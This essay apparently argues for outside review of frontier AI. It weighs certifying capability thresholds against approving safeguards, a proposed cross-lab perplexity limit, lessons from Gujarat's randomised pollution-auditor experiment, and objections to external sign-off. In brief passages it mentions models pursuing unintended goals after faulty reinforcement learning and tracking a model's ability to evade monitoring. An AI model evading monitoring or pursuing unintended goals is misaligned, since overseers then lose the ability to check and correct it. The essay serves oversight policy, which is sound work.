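An outsider could approve the finding that a model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, the finding that its safeguards are good enough, or both. Most proposals concentrate on the safeguards. But if a developer wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold, the stronger safeguards required above it never come up for approval.

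Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 models have crossed a dangerous threshold. Their developers fail to recognise this in 30 cases and release those models with ordinary safeguards, which are inadequate. They add stronger safeguards to the other 70, but overrate those safeguards in one case in five, or 14 models. Suppose also that an outsider would miss only ten of the 100 crossings and overrate one set of safeguards in ten.

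| What the outsider decides | Crossings missed | Safeguards overrated | Models released with inadequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 14 of 70 | 44 |
| Whether safeguards are adequate | 30 | 7 of 70 | 37 |
| Whether a model has crossed the threshold | 10 | 18 of 90 | 28 |
| Both | 10 | 9 of 90 | 19 |

With these figures, having an outsider certify the threshold helps more than having one grade the safeguards. The opposite would be true if developers rarely missed a crossing but often overrated their safeguards. Nobody knows the real error rates, but the "distortive pressure" that Karnofsky described at Anthropic is a reason to worry about the threshold.

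Certifying a threshold and approving safeguards also require different evidence. An assessor certifying a threshold needs good tools, enough time and access to the model without its safeguards. An assessor approving safeguards needs to see the live filters, the security controls and how staff respond to alarms. A laboratory that is excellent at testing for bioweapon knowledge may be unable to judge whether thieves could steal the model.

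One success proves that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave up early, as Google's Project Naptime showed. Under a cautious rule, a developer would therefore treat a model as having crossed the threshold until an outsider agreed that it hadn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have each voluntarily applied the first half of that rule. The outsider would also have to assess the model before the company used it heavily in-house, because some of this year's break-ins happened during tests of unreleased models.

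EU law already gives an outsider part of this role. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if the developer disagrees. A developer whose model exceeds the Act's computing threshold can argue that it poses no such risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission's decision determines only which legal duties apply, and each company still judges whether its model has crossed the capability thresholds in its own framework.

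### A capability limit shared by rivals

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a threshold that would apply to every leading developer. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, companies would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

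Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to text. If the model gave the next fragment a 40% chance and that fragment appeared, the loss on it is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. This loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to resolve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity, which is the number of equally likely continuations the model is in effect guessing among, fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

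Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. They do suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Somebody would therefore have to certify that a model had reached the limit and that monitoring was good enough to go past it. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair until somebody names a number, but a numerical limit would bind a company more tightly than a promise of "sufficient" safeguards.

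Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first problem with limiting loss is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which later rewards the model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

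Companies could also raise a model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict text containing a Z very badly. If one fragment in 1,000 had a Z and the model's loss on each of those was 100, its average loss would rise by 0.1, which is over 40% of the gap between 0.76 and 0.99.

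Third, Kaplan worries that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that pursue unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a limit might at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit led those companies to put all their effort into later stages of training.

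Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development, and consider it harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.76 at Anthropic. An outsider could fix that by keeping a secret sample of text and running every company's model on it. The outsider would have to score the models per character, because companies split text into fragments differently. This would be a small job compared with judging a safety case. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan raises the idea of evaluators inside the companies, whereas neither OpenAI essay includes outside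 checks.

### When Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

If outsiders are to check AI companies, it matters who hires them. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

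Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons each year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. An auditing firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them all. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely used them.

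The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
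- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Near the end of the experiment, technicians also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. At these plants, 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

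Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, lowering the rate to about 6%. The gap held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditing firms working under both systems at the same time, with firms reporting more truthfully on plants that hadn't hired them.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system emitted on average 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than plants under the old one. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for readings far above the limit.

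The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much either random assignment or the repeat readings would achieve without the other. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat's audits carries over most directly to AI. An AI company that picks its own reviewer can decline to hire a harsh one again, and the reviewer knows it. Gujarat already had auditor rotation and the threat of decertification, but neither kept the auditors honest. This is a reason to doubt AI auditing schemes that rely on a code of conduct while the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

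The repeat measurements are harder to copy for AI. A technician in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. No such limit exists for catastrophic AI risk, and two careful reviewers can honestly disagree about the same evidence. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second auditor, both might give the answer they expected from the other.

A second team can check some parts of an AI risk assessment without agreeing on how much risk is tolerable. It can rerun a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, repeat a capability test with better tools, or check whether a filter is switched on. A surprise check of the filters could have revealed within weeks that Anthropic's bioweapon filters weren't running on its contractors' conversations.

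Random assignment is also less effective in a tiny market. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors. If only three organisations can review a frontier model, each will review the same few companies repeatedly, whoever assigns them. Central payment would still help, because a company couldn't punish a harsh review by withholding next year's fee.

Gujarat's auditors could not close a plant, but they reported to a regulator that could. Their honest reports changed what the plants did because the regulator could act on them. METR's honest reviews of Anthropic were not backed by a regulator with that power.

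### Objections to an outside decision

Opponents of external sign-off often argue first that too few people could do it. Anthropic writes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its Risk Reports, and calls its own reviews an experiment. The shortage is real today, but the amount of work is not enormous. If six developers each submitted three safety cases a year, and each case took six reviewers six weeks, the work would take 648 person-weeks, or about 14 full-time staff. Anthropic also suggests letting one analysis cover a whole category of models to reduce the work. The harder problem is paying reviewers who could earn far more at the companies they review. Williams and Freund reply that companies could help create the missing organisations by committing in advance to work with them.

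Delay is also a drawback, since a better model may help doctors or people who defend computer systems. If the reviewers already worked inside the company, they could do much of the review during training and leave only a short final check. The law would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would reward a developer for overwhelming the agency with paperwork, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed agency halt the industry by accident. The queues for notified bodies after 2021 show how a shortage of reviewers can hold up products. Urgent repairs to safeguards should be exempt from prior approval, because waiting for it would leave a known weakness open.

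An agency can also come to share the views of the industry it oversees, as the House committee's staff concluded about the FAA and Boeing. Or it can serve the government of the day, as the Commerce Secretary's talk of American interests suggested in the case of Fable 5. Either kind of favouritism would be harder to hide if the agency published its criterion in advance and its reasons afterwards, particularly if a separate body rechecked some of its decisions. In Gujarat, the same audit firms were lenient or strict depending on who paid them and who checked their work. Favouritism may therefore depend as much on how an institution works as on the people in it.

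Sharing a full safety case can be dangerous because it might describe how to get past a bioweapon filter or where a company's security is weak, and every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Reviewers can reduce that risk by examining the evidence at the developer's premises, as METR's staff did using Anthropic's equipment. Nuclear and aviation regulators also handle secrets routinely. Anthropic promises that in a formal external review it will redact only what the law or its own legal rights require, and won't withhold material merely because it is sensitive, so at least one developer thinks it can manage this risk. Testers can also cause harm directly, as the UK AI Security Institute did by leaving internet access on, so they need safety rules too.

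False assurance seems to me the most serious of these objections.

A certificate can make everyone less careful, including the developer. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a reviewer passes every safe model and 40% of the dangerous ones. Then 4.3% of approved models are dangerous (0.04 ÷ 0.94), less than half the rate without review. But suppose developers relax because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes, and one model in four is now dangerous. Then 11.8% of approved models are dangerous (0.10 ÷ 0.85), which is more than the 10% there would have been without any review.

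The early version of SB 813 would have increased this danger by letting a certificate protect a developer in court. Amodei argues instead, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". A developer that stays liable for its mistakes has a reason to keep looking for them after an outsider has approved the model. Stating how thorough the review was, as AVERI suggests, would help customers judge how much to trust a pass.

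Finally, a country that makes its companies wait may lose ground to rivals elsewhere. A short review reduces a company's lead less than it seems to. If every model waits 30 days while the company trains the next one, a six-month lead becomes a five-month lead in models in use, and it doesn't shrink further with each release. A year-long refusal would outlast that lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills meant to slow China, including a Chip Security bill. The EU can also apply its rules to any company that wants to sell there. Neither answer deals with a foreign developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download.

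### Taking the trigger away from the developer

Governments could let the organisation that creates a residual risk judge whether it is acceptable, without making outside review depend on that judgement. This would cost less than a licensing agency and would work for data protection as well as AI.

One way is to audit a random sample of "acceptable" findings. Data protection authorities can already demand a DPIA under Article 58 of the GDPR, but they have no list to choose from. The law would need to make controllers register each DPIA, perhaps with its residual risk score. In the earlier €1 million example, the chance of getting caught had to be at least 10% to deter a company. If the authority can prove its case half the time, it has to reopen one assessment in five, the same rate as in Gujarat.

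That would be too many audits for a large country. If Spain produced 12,600 DPIAs a year (an invented figure), its authority, which answered nine consultations in 2025, would have to carry out 2,520 audits. A smaller sample would deter less but would still show how common underrating is. If auditors reopened 100 assessments and found 20 underrated, the true share would probably lie between 13% and 29%.

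The register might also show scores clustered just below the limit, as the false readings were in Gujarat. An honest controller may produce the same pattern, because it stops adding safeguards once it has met its target. The authority could use the cluster to decide which scores to check, but it would need a fresh assessment to find out whether they were wrong.

Another option is to require consultation whenever the inherent risk is high, as Article 36(1) literally says. The bus company would then have to consult about its cameras however highly it rated its managers. Applying this rule to every DPIA would overwhelm the authorities. If each of those 12,600 cases took 40 hours, Spain would need about 300 more staff. A member state could limit the duty to a few kinds of processing, such as software that can cause people to lose pay. Frontier AI would produce far fewer cases, since a handful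 of companies release a few major models a year. A regulator could review all of them rather than a random sample.

An inherent-risk trigger still depends on someone's estimate of that risk. A controller can make the estimate too low by counting its planned safeguards, and an AI company can do so by testing its model half-heartedly. Triggers that an outsider can verify, such as the type of processing or the computing power used in training, are cruder but harder to manipulate.

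A third change would let someone else choose the reviewer. Anthropic already does this in part, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers the company selects. The EU's AI Office could go further by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, assigning one to each model and paying them from a levy on developers. The company would still decide whether to release, but it could no longer pick a lenient evaluator or claim that it had looked for an evaluator and found none. The AI Office could then restrict the model if the report was unfavourable. California has no comparable power, so the decision there would remain with the developer.
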